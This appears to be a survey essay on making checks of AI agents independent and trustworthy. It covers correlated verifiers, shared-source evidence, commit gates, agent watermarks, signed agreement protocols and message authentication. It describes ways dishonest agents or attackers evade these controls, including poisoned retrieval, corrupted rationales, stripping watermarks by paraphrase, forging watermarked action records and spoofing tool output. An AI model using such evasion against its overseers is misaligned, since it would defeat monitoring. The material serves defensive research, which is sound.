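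Suppose 30% of the verdicts are positive and 153 of 1,000 wrong answers pass both times. If the verdicts were independent, we would expect 90, so the estimated correlation is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. With five verdicts per answer, the share of wrong answers that pass all five times directly estimates m₅, without assuming a beta distribution. The operator can repeat the test with correct answers to see whether extra checks will do harm.

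The accuracy ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one verifier that always accepts 10% of wrong answers and another that accepts the same 10% only 97% of the time. Accuracy can never exceed 91% with the first verifier but can approach 100% with the second. Five verdicts per answer gave nearly identical results for the two verifiers, but fifty were enough to tell them apart.

Han's theorems hold for any verifier whose verdicts are exchangeable, but all the tests use simulated data. In one test with 4,000 items and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per item gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact estimate. In another, a beta distribution fitted to eight verdicts per item predicted 95.4% accuracy after five checks; the true value was 95.3%. Because the simulated verdicts came from the same model that Han fitted to them, these results confirm that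 the estimation method works but not that real verifiers behave this way.

Iyengar tested a related method on real judges, using majority verdicts. With 64 candidate answers per GPQA question, a fit that used the same acceptance rates for every question predicted that taking nine verdicts instead of one would raise accuracy by 10.0 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.8 points. The judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty, and a fit that allowed for this predicted a gain of 4.6 points. An operator who measures a verifier on easy questions could therefore misjudge how much extra checks will help on harder ones.

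## What makes a second check independent

The same number of reports can contain very different amounts of evidence, as Bara (2026) shows with an example in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. Three analysts predict that a firm will default on its debts. One has examined the firm's accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with three different arguments, but they all took their information from one credit report. If the credit report is wrong, all three are probably wrong.

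A second check can use a different model, different evidence or a different method. To check an invoice, a firm could have another model read the same scan, ask the supplier what it billed, or have a program add up the line items and compare the sum with the total on the invoice.

### When a report adds nothing

Bara gives an exact condition for a report that adds no evidence. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports that the receiver already has, and Z a new report. The new report adds nothing if

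I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. Bara calls a report that adds nothing an epistemic Sybil, by analogy with Sybil identities. An honest agent can produce one by summarizing or translating a report the receiver already has. The same summary would inform a receiver who had not seen the original.

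If several agents base their reports only on the same document, the reports together cannot contain more information about a fact than the document does (the data-processing inequality). A second reading can still help if the first one missed something.

A receiver usually can't tell from the reports alone whether they share a source. Suppose half of all invoices are genuine, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both call an invoice genuine. If the second agent copied the first, the invoice is genuine with probability 70%. If they judged independently, the probability is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. The receiver sees the same two verdicts either way, so a rule that uses only the verdicts must give one answer for both cases. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by about 7 percentage points in each. Similar wording can hint at copying, but independent agents may use the same words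 and a copier can rephrase.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas in more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class language model. The model read memos about fictional companies and calculated each company's total revenue from three figures, such as one segment's sales as a percentage of another's. The memos themselves were inaccurate, with a typical error of 50 when the average revenue was 500. A program combined the model's reports into an estimate and a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

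With one report per company, the intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. When a program treated 32 reports on the same memo as independent, its intervals contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. The estimates had hardly improved, but the intervals had shrunk as though there were 32 separate memos. Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. The intervals contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16, so the problem was treating reports on the same memo as independent.

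A program that knew which reports came from the same memo did much better, with coverage between 85% and 94% for up to 32 reports. Coverage was still below 95% mainly because the model tended to repeat its own reading errors, which had a correlation of 0.72. Correcting for this as well brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler method fall short, but estimated the correction from a separate set of memos.

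Two reports on the same memo have a correlation of about 0.81 because they share the memo's own error and the model repeats its reading errors. By Kish's formula, 32 such reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even if the model's reading errors had been independent, the 32 reports would have been worth only about 2.9 independent reports.

Filtering out reports with similar text did not reliably remove reports that shared a source. Bara took four reports that came either from one memo or from four. A program then rewrote their explanations in similar or different words without changing the estimates. A filter that groups similar texts found 1.4 more groups when the wording differed, but only 0.04 more when there were four memos instead of one. At every similarity threshold, the filter either merged at least 84.6% of pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of pairs from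 the same memo. The wording was deliberately misleading, so a filter may do better on ordinary reports.

### What a record of ancestry can settle

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes counting two claims as independent only if their recorded evidence roots do not overlap. Signed logs are one way to keep such records. Under this rule, five web pages that all repeat one forum post would not count as independent, but Bara points out that separate roots do not guarantee independence. Two sensors can suffer from the same interference, and two documents can depend on a third that nobody recorded. Two agents might also fill gaps in separate documents from the same training data.

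The record of an agent's sources may also be false, because an agent that gains influence by appearing independent has a reason to hide them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the claimed origin of a message changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Whoever controls the text can therefore give a message more weight by adding a more impressive origin.

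In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, with each report right 65% of the time. Even with an accurate record, the correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Weight of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
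|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A common instruction is to count each source only once, which is correct only in the last row of the table. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. Adding the instruction made their answers less accurate, and at a correlation of zero it added 0.044 to an unavoidable average squared error of 0.133. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it when the correlation was high and hurt it when the correlation was low. The best models can do this calculation, but someone has to supply the correlation, which is rarely known in practice.

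### Whether models trace claims to their origin

Many models do not use information about shared sources even when they can see it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of web pages about fictional subjects, such as the founding date of an invented town. In 100 pairs of sets, the pages had the same neutral style, and only two citation links differed. The pages in one set of each pair all traced back to a single origin, while those in the other traced back to two independent origins. The table shows how many claims six of the models presented as established fact.

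| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three models in the table changed their answers decisively because of the links. The six models not shown behaved more like the last three.

Spelling out the links between sources was not enough for the weakest model. In a related test where every claim went back to one unreliable source, GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 of 30 claims as established after it received a full list of which page cited which. It presented none that way when it instead received a verdict on the kind of source. Jiao and colleagues therefore suggest that a capable model should judge the sources once and pass its verdict on with the claim. Four cheaper models that received correct verdicts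 accepted none of 400 poorly sourced claims and all 384 well-sourced ones. However, they also accepted 159 of 164 claims when the verdict was wrong, so this approach depends on the first model judging the sources correctly.

### A different model or a different source

Agreement between different models means little if they all read the same bad material. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that when every retrieved document had been poisoned, three models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time.

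*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) compares the effects of changing the model that does the check and changing the source of its data. The agents in the study proposed actions on simulated computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a file. In one example, an agent wants to update a database from version 4 to version 5, which requires approval. Someone has revoked the approval, but the agent's outdated data still shows it. A second model that reads the same data will probably approve the update. An independent source with its own copy of the records would probably show that the approval was revoked.

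Two checks had to approve each action. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, always ran the first check, using data from the same upstream source as the agent's. The second check used either the same model or Phi-4-mini, another small model, and either the shared source or an independent one. The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

| Fault | Same model, shared source | Different model, shared source | Same model, independent source | Different model, independent source |
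|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own reading is out of date | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| The shared source is out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| An update is incomplete | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| The result of an earlier action is ambiguous | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source is out of date | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All faults together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

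Zheng and colleagues started with two checks by the same model on a shared source. Changing the model reduced wrong approvals by 11.3 percentage points, and changing the source reduced them by 40.9. They also replaced the language models with simple programs whose errors were independent by design. Two different programs still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when both used the shared source, compared with 22.8% when one used an independent source. So even fully independent checkers are of limited use when their data is wrong.

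Much of the benefit seems to come from better data rather than a second opinion. Qwen3-4B's check on the independent source approved 37.3% of unsafe proposals by itself, and adding its check on the shared source reduced this only to 33.3%. On the shared source, Phi-4-mini alone approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals, about the same as the pair. On the independent source, Phi-4-mini also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals, so its strictness partly explains the 22.9% in the last column.

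The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. Zheng and colleagues chose how often each source failed, and in most scenarios the independent source was out of date only 10% of the time. A real company's second database might be out of date more often, or might copy its data from the first.

### When the checker can't use the evidence

The advantage of an independent source disappeared in a test on FinQA, a set of questions about financial documents. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Better evidence doesn't help a model that can't work out the answer from it. Even in the main experiment, Qwen3-4B's verdicts were right only 68.7% of the time when it used the independent source. Stronger models might benefit more from a good source, but Zheng and colleagues did not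 test any.

In a test of 192 unsafe proposals, 92.2% were still unsafe after the agent that made the proposal looked at the shared source and tried again. With the independent source, 69.8% were still unsafe. Showing the agent better evidence is therefore not enough, and a separate check that can block the action is still necessary.

Using an independent source can take more resources, so Zheng and colleagues built a controller that decides when to use one. They counted a model's check as one unit of resources on the shared source and three on the independent source, an exact check by a program as two, and a decision by a person as ten. The controller chooses among 37 short plans using information an operator would have, such as the age of the data. Compared with a vote by two models on the shared source that used the same average resources, it cut the share of proposals that led to unsafe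 actions from 27.8% to 12.7% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 40.6% to 51.7%. It was less reliable on unfamiliar problems. A version meant to keep unsafe actions below 5% had a rate of 26% on one kind of fault that was missing from its training data.

### When a second model helps

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares different reviewers given the same evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude in separate sessions. The mixed pair also found 4 percentage points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, but that difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different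 model.

The result also varied between runs. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its matches by hand. The overlap between reviews is still some evidence that the models noticed different things. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their correct findings, while Claude's reviews shared 37% to 46% with those of other models.

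*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for stronger models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures do not necessarily contradict the high correlations between model families described earlier, because a low overlap can still be more than chance would produce. If two judges each err independently on 15% of items, both will be wrong on only about 8% of the items that at least one gets wrong.

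A stronger checker can also be more useful than a different one. In one task from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent had to find the fifth most similar document in a collection. GPT-5.6-luna accepted a wrong answer because the agent had loaded the right software, while GPT-5.6-terra found no evidence that the document ranked fifth. Terra was better at finding relevant evidence, but both models made mistakes about what a task required.

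### Changes after the last check

A correct check on an independent source can also become outdated before the agent acts. A manager might revoke approval for a payment one second after the last verifier confirms it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real database with eight arrangements of checks, running each arrangement 216 times. In 36 of those runs, another program changed the data between the last check and the action.

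In these 36 runs, every arrangement that relied only on models made the same 12 unsafe changes, whether or not it used an independent source. The remedy was to check inside a transaction, a group of database operations that no other program can interrupt with a conflicting change. A program that checked some of the conditions just before the transaction allowed 16 unsafe changes, more than the models did, partly because the models rejected many proposals, including safe ones. When the program checked the same conditions inside the transaction, it allowed 9, all involving conditions it did not check, such as whether an approval had been revoked. A program that checked every condition inside the transaction allowed no unsafe changes in any of the 216 runs and completed 81% of the tasks safely.

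With only twelve kinds of task, the difference between 16 and nine was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the reason for it is clear, since no earlier check can detect a later change. The experiment forced these last-moment changes, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice. Its result also applies only to conditions the database can check, such as whether an approval is still valid, and not to whether the manager should have given it.

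### Solving the problem a second way

When there is no second source, an agent can still approach the problem differently. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai et al., 2025) describes one such method for programming. The method changes the problem enough that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake, but keeps an exact correspondence between solutions to the two versions, so a program can check whether they match.

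In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the problem the same and change the language of the answer. The answers are formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do so that software can check code against them. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications for this task. Only five were correct, and eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

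Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications in an ordinary formal language.
2. A program cuts these into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Each language can express all ten specifications, but the program makes the cuts in different places, so the same statement has a different structure in each language.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language. The system accepts one only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

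When two specifications in the ordinary language were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+, a set of basic programming tasks. With one specification in each of the two new languages, the rate fell to 21.9%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Some errors still matched because both languages came from the same ten specifications, so the model could repeat a misunderstanding found in most of them.

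The accepted specifications were also correct more often than those chosen by voting. Across three model settings, about 60% were correct on HumanEval+, compared with 52% for voting, and about 57% were correct on LiveCodeBench, compared with 43%. However, the method accepted a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. The low acceptance rate is reasonable because the model's original samples contained a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

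The differences between the languages had to be designed carefully. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a random half of the original specifications, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by about 15%. Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an unclear task. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears in another word, but left the answer undefined when the word to be rotated was empty. The result in this case was yes under most specifications in one language and no under most in the other, so only the person who set the task could decide which was correct.

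### A test for stronger models

So far, the best-supported way to make a second check independent is to use a new source of evidence, provided that the original source may be wrong and the checker can understand the new one. Using a different method also helps, although the gain from the two-language method is modest. The benefit of using a different model is less certain because the experiments do not separate the effect of a different model from the effect of a better or stricter one.

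A more decisive experiment would use current models and vary the model, the source and the method separately. The models should have similar false-accept and false-reject rates when they work alone, so that any gain from combining them must come from their differences. Every arrangement should check the same proposals with the same budget. The experiment should also include a single check that uses the independent source, to show whether a second opinion adds anything once the data is good. Sources should fail about as often as they do in real companies, since a higher failure rate would make an independent source look more valuable than it is.

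If each arrangement checks a different set of proposals, about 900 wrong proposals per arrangement would be enough to distinguish a false-accept rate of 20% from one of 15% in four experiments out of five. Giving every arrangement the same proposals should reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between proposals would then affect all the arrangements equally.

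## Whether text can be tied to its author and its meaning

Signatures and records of sources have to accompany a message, but most messages between agents are ordinary prose, which is poorly suited to cryptography. If one agent writes "Invoice 81 is unpaid, and the amount is correct" and another drops the comma, the meaning stays the same but the hash changes completely, so the signature no longer matches. Two honest agents might also write "Invoice 81 is unpaid" and "No payment has gone out for invoice 81," and comparing the hashes would not reveal that they agree.

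Text also loses its signature when someone copies it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that a person who pastes an agent's answer into an email leaves behind the records of how it was produced, and nobody can link the answer to those records again from the text alone.

A model's provider could keep a ledger of every prompt and response and look up disputed text there. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) treats such a ledger as the ideal that practical methods approximate. In its strict version, text is attributable to the provider only if it is an exact excerpt from a recorded response, so removing a comma from the middle of a passage would prevent a match. A watermark avoids the lookup by putting a statistical pattern into the words, where it survives copying.

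### Text that carries its own mark

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a scored list of candidates. A simple watermark uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick half of the vocabulary to favor, and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. In unmarked text, about half of the tokens will be favored. If 130 out of 200 are, someone with the key can be fairly confident that the text carries the mark, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

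At best, such a mark shows which model wrote a text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that the mark does not show which customer's account ran the model, and thousands of agents may share one model.

Nian and colleagues' method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent its own key:

1. While an agent writes, its key and the preceding token determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary. Software then adjusts the tokens' scores slightly, following a pattern specific to that agent.
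2. An auditor who holds all the keys later computes how well each token of the finished text fits each agent's pattern, and averages the results over a sliding window of 64 tokens.
3. A change in how clearly one agent's pattern dominates suggests that one author stopped and another started. The auditor marks a boundary there and assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

Nian and colleagues tested this on teams of four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The auditor assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The better of two older text watermarks, with a separate key for each agent, scored 2 to 7 percentage points lower. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, guessing from the text alone, assigned at most about a third of the tokens correctly. With six agents they got 19% to 22% right, hardly better than the 17% expected from random guessing.

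The recovered names can help identify which agent caused a failure. When agents' names were removed from transcripts of failed runs, standard methods identified the responsible agent at most 4% of the time. This rose to 22% to 24% with names recovered from the watermark, compared with 33% to 54% when the watermarked transcripts kept the agents' names. The watermark had no measurable effect on the agents' accuracy in math, but each test had only 100 problems, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

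The method needs a fair amount of text from each agent. Accuracy was highest with the 64-token window, roughly 50 English words. It fell to about 81% with 16 tokens, where chance has more influence, and to 64–77% with 256 tokens, where the window often covers several authors. An agent that contributes one short sentence to a long report will therefore be hard to identify.

Light rewriting has a limited effect on accuracy. When Nian and colleagues translated the text into French and back, accuracy fell by 2.4%, and with Chinese it fell by 5.3%. But they made the task easier by giving the auditor the true boundaries, and they did not test rewriting meant to remove the mark. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, passing text through a second model destroys the pattern of an ordinary watermark while keeping the meaning, so a dishonest agent can easily evade this kind of watermark.

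Implicit Execution Tracing assumes that agents cooperate. Each agent's software has to apply the mark, and everyone has to trust the auditor. Unlike the public key for a digital signature, the key that detects an agent's pattern can also produce it. A dishonest auditor, or anyone who steals the registry of keys, could therefore write text that appears to come from any registered agent. Nian and colleagues do not study forgery. Their method suits a company that wants to find out which of its own agents wrote a faulty paragraph, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute between companies.

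### Marks in what an agent does

Rewriting an agent's report does not change which tools the agent used. *AgentMark* (2026) argues that text watermarks leave decisions such as the choice of tool unmarked, and puts an identifier into those decisions instead. For example, an agent may be almost equally inclined to check the supplier database or the contract first. A secret key can settle such choices, and over many steps they form a pattern that the owner can detect.

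Earlier methods of this kind tied the mark to the exact names of tools, so renaming the tools hid it. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) instead groups tools with similar descriptions and ties the mark to the groups. A key determines which pairs of consecutive groups are favored, and the agent usually picks a favored option from those it was already considering. To test a record, the owner counts the favored steps and compares the count with those under 300 wrong keys.

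Ji and colleagues tested their method with five small open-weight models on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require software tools, checking 20 task records at a time. After another model reworded the tools' names and descriptions, their method detected 49% to 66% of the marks, compared with 5% to 17% for a method based on exact names. Without rewording, the exact-name method detected 100% and theirs detected 71% to 84%. The rewording made AgentMark's standard 64-bit identifier undetectable, but a shorter 16-bit version survived in 63% of cases, compared with 53% for Ji and colleagues' method on the same records.

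The mark also changes which tools the agent chooses. Its choice matched the one it would have made without the mark only 72% to 83% of the time. Ji and colleagues did not run the chosen tools, so the effect on the quality of the agent's work is unknown.

Ji and colleagues' main advance is a defense against forgery, in which an attacker tries to pass off its own agent's record as someone else's. If the groups of tools are public, an attacker can work out which ones the key favors from a single marked record. Their method therefore groups the tools with a secret calculation. The table shows how often forged records passed. The tests with new actions used slightly different settings from the tests with copied steps.

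| Record | Passed as the owner's |
|---|---|
| New actions, public groups | 100% |
| New actions, secret groups | About 1% in the best-protected setup |
| Copied steps in shuffled order | 0% (one model tested) |
| Copied stretches of consecutive steps | 62–94% |
| New sequences built from pairs of steps seen in the owner's records | 76–98% |
| The owner's genuine records | 88–98% |

Keeping the key secret helps against an attacker who has to guess which new actions it favors, but not against one who copies the owner's steps, which already carry the mark. Forgeries pass less often when a smaller share of their steps is copied. With one model, 44% passed when three quarters of the steps came from the owner, and 12% when half did. Checking longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker who knows their length can copy longer sequences. Ji and colleagues describe watermarks as signals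 of origin rather than a means of authentication, which seems right given the last three rows.

Another October paper, *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), makes the key depend on a new identifier for each session. If the key is reused across sessions, an attacker can learn the owner's preferences from old logs, and forgeries succeed more often as the attacker sees more logs. With a new identifier for each session, only one forgery passed detection and none was attributed to the owner. But whoever checks the record must learn which session it belongs to from a source the attacker can't edit. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably such marks can be recovered when an agent's working context keeps changing.

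### Certifying that agents mean the same thing

A watermark may identify an author, but a receiver may care more about whether several agents reached the same conclusion for compatible reasons. Xu, Ounis and colleagues built a protocol intended to certify this kind of agreement. They tested it with ten GPT-4o mini agents, up to two of which could be dishonest. Each agent judged claims about the climate by giving a verdict ("support," "refute" or "insufficient evidence") and a short written rationale.

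The protocol takes the most common verdict, which needs at least five votes. A small model turns each rationale behind that verdict into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The protocol then looks for at least five rationales whose embeddings are close together, computes their central point, rounds it and hashes it together with the verdict. Five agents sign this hash, and at least three of them are honest because at most two can be dishonest. If the rationales are too far apart, the agents can sign the verdict alone if it leads the next most common one.

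Rounding is meant to turn similar texts into identical bytes, but it can fail because the embedding model can give slightly different results on different computers. When Xu and colleagues encoded the same texts again, the numbers changed by up to about 0.0000004. If such a change moves a number across a rounding boundary, the hash changes.

Xu and colleagues proved that certifying meaning settles no more cases than a signed majority does if both must guarantee the honest agents' most common verdict. Suppose at most f of n agents are dishonest. If the winning verdict leads by more than f votes, it would still lead without the dishonest votes, so it is also the most common verdict among the honest agents. To guarantee this by certifying meaning, the protocol needs a group of similar rationales larger than (n + f)/2. All members of that group share a verdict, so any other verdict has fewer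 than (n − f)/2 votes. The winning verdict therefore leads by more than f votes, and a signed majority would have been enough.

With ten agents, two of them liars, the group must have at least seven members. Any other verdict then has at most three votes, so the group leads by at least four, which exceeds the required lead of three. In tests on 50 claims, the full protocol and a plain signed majority decided exactly the same claims when both had to meet these conditions. Both methods decided 72% of the claims when the dishonest agents answered without seeing the others' messages, and 64% when they could read those messages first.

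Xu and colleagues' protocol certified a wrong result under the looser conditions they used at first. Five honest agents had answered "insufficient evidence" and three had answered "support." Two dishonest agents also answered "support," creating a five-to-five tie that the protocol's fixed rule broke in favor of "support." The five rationales for "support" were similar enough to pass, so the protocol certified the verdict of the honest minority. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote before the protocol certifies meaning.

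### Honest agents vary too much

A certificate of meaning could still be useful if it kept bad reasoning out. To test this, Xu and colleagues had dishonest agents give the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupt the rationale. Some widened a claim's scope, for example by changing a time span, and others replaced the reasoning with an argument the cited evidence did not support. In a pilot on ten claims, every certified result included corrupted reasoning.

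The filter failed because honest rationales varied widely. The protocol accepted rationales up to 0.65 radians (37 degrees) from the center. Typical corrupted rationales were 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. The typical honest rationale was closer, at 0.53 radians, but one in ten honest rationales was more than 0.99 radians away. A limit loose enough to accept 90% of honest rationales would therefore also accept most corrupted ones.

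Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter can work on such varied rationales, but another of their results contradicts this. They tried a much simpler test that compares each rationale with the words most of the others use. In a larger experiment with 200 corrupted and 400 honest rationales, it caught 38% to 80% of the corrupted ones, depending on the attack, while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the embeddings caught at most 8%. Embedding models learn to ignore differences in wording, and the attack consisted of small ones. The word test also gives the same result on every computer. An attacker could probably evade it by reusing the honest agents' words while reversing how they relate, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

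They then varied the agents' required answer format, using eight claims and 16 corrupted answers per format. The attacks were cruder than before, so these results can be compared with each other but not with the earlier ones.

| Format | Typical honest distance | Distance that covers 90% of honest answers | Typical corrupted distance | Caught by embeddings | Caught by word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
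| Free text, up to 120 words | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 38% | 81% |
| Fixed fields, such as direction and scope | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 50% | 75% |
| Short answer, up to 6 words | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

With short answers, honest agents gave nearly identical responses, and the typical corrupted answer lay well outside the range of most honest ones. Xu and colleagues consider the choice of format more important than the choice of protocol or embedding model. The benefit looks less certain in the last column, where the better filter caught 13 of 16 corrupted free-text answers but only 8 of 16 short ones. Short answers do make agreement easy to certify, because an ordinary hash is enough when honest agents write the same few words, but the agents are then no longer certifying a line of reasoning.

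A signed embedding may still be useful to an auditor who cannot see the original texts, perhaps because a company has deleted them for privacy. Xu and colleagues gave such an auditor 150 faithful restatements of a group's conclusions and 200 corrupted ones. By comparing each statement with the signed embedding, the auditor caught 21% of the corrupted statements and wrongly rejected 5% of the faithful ones. The detection rate was 29% for statements with replaced reasoning but only 10% for those with a changed scope. A hash of the original texts was useless for this task because neither faithful paraphrases nor corrupted statements match it. An auditor could therefore use the embedding to pick out some statements for closer review, but could not rely on it to approve them.

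### Where a message seems to come from

These methods matter only if they affect what the receiving agent does. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, distinguishes three kinds of information about a message's origin: a claim in the text, such as "my calculator showed 137"; the message's place in the conversation, such as the slot for tool results; and authentication by something outside the text.

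Both the slot an answer arrived in and claims about its source influenced the models. In tests on arithmetic problems, all nine models accepted wrong answers more often in tool results than in user messages. Within a user's message, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is," by a median of about 18 percentage points. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues described earlier, by contrast, labels for the sender made almost no difference. The size of the effect probably depends on the task and the wording, but designers can't count on models to ignore an unsupported claim.

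A model can't determine who wrote a message by reading it more carefully. Suppose a bank's interface returns "Verified balance: $4,200," and on another day an attacker puts exactly the same characters in the same place. Any rule that looks only at the text must give the attacker's message as much weight as the bank's.

The remedy is a message authentication code, a short value that the tool computes from its output with a secret key. Software outside the conversation checks the code before the text reaches the model. An attacker without the key almost certainly cannot produce a valid code, however convincing the text is. The signed messages in Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages serve a similar purpose between agents.

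It seems safer for this software to block a message that fails the check than to pass it on with a warning, because a model may recognize that a message is bad and still use it. In the same study, twelve models judged proposed solutions to logic puzzles and then solved the puzzles with those solutions in view. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected.

Authenticating a message's origin also verifies only one step of its path. If a search tool signs its results, the receiver knows that the tool returned a certain web page, but not who wrote the page.

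### What remains uncertified

Suppose the payment agent receives the sentence "The supplier has confirmed its new bank account." A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these words. If someone pastes the sentence into a longer report without the signature, a watermark may show which cooperating agent wrote it, although one sentence is probably too short for a watermark to be detected. If at most two agents are dishonest, five agents' signatures on the verdict "confirmed" show that at least three honest agents agreed.

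All of this evidence could be valid even if the supplier had confirmed nothing. The agents may all have read the same forged email. Similarly, a calculator's message can carry a valid authentication code and still give 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat records of origin as a support for trust, and also want agents to demonstrate competence and make claims that others can test. A program can check the arithmetic by redoing it, but to check the claim about the bank account, someone has to call the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the email.

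## Whether a reputation can attach to an agent that can be copied or changed

A firm can't phone a supplier to check every claim it receives, so it will look for agents it can trust. A reputation score could help, but only if the agent that earned the score is the one now sending the message. An operator can abandon an agent's name or make fifty copies of the agent, neither of which a person can easily do with their own identity. The operator can also replace the language model behind a well-rated name without telling anyone.

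### Results from before language models

In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer could tell whether two names on a network belong to two different parties. Without an authority to vouch for them, two names can only prove that they are separate by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a checker might send each name a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and demand the answers within that minute. Douceur proved that such tests leave four gaps:

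1. A party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve ten puzzles at once and present ten names.
2. If the checker tests names at different times, one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and present any number of names.
3. If the checker also accepts any name that, say, ten accepted names vouch for, a group that gets ten names accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes.
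4. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different name to each group of ten. With 100 honest participants, that gives the attacker ten names, each with ten honest vouchers.

Closing these gaps would require everyone to have nearly the same resources and to run all the tests at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system. The alternative is a central authority that gives each party one name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person that each party has only one. For agents, that would mean checking the people or companies that run them.

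Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how well cooperation holds up when people can freely change their names. In their model, many players with finite lives repeatedly meet at random and either cooperate or cheat, occasionally by mistake. If players treated newcomers as well as established partners, a cheater could take a new name and lose nothing. To deter this, newcomers must do worse than established players by at least as much as a cheater stands to gain. Honest newcomers have to accept the same treatment because nobody can tell them from returning cheaters. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that no other equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior that no player can gain by abandoning on their own, sustains significantly more cooperation.

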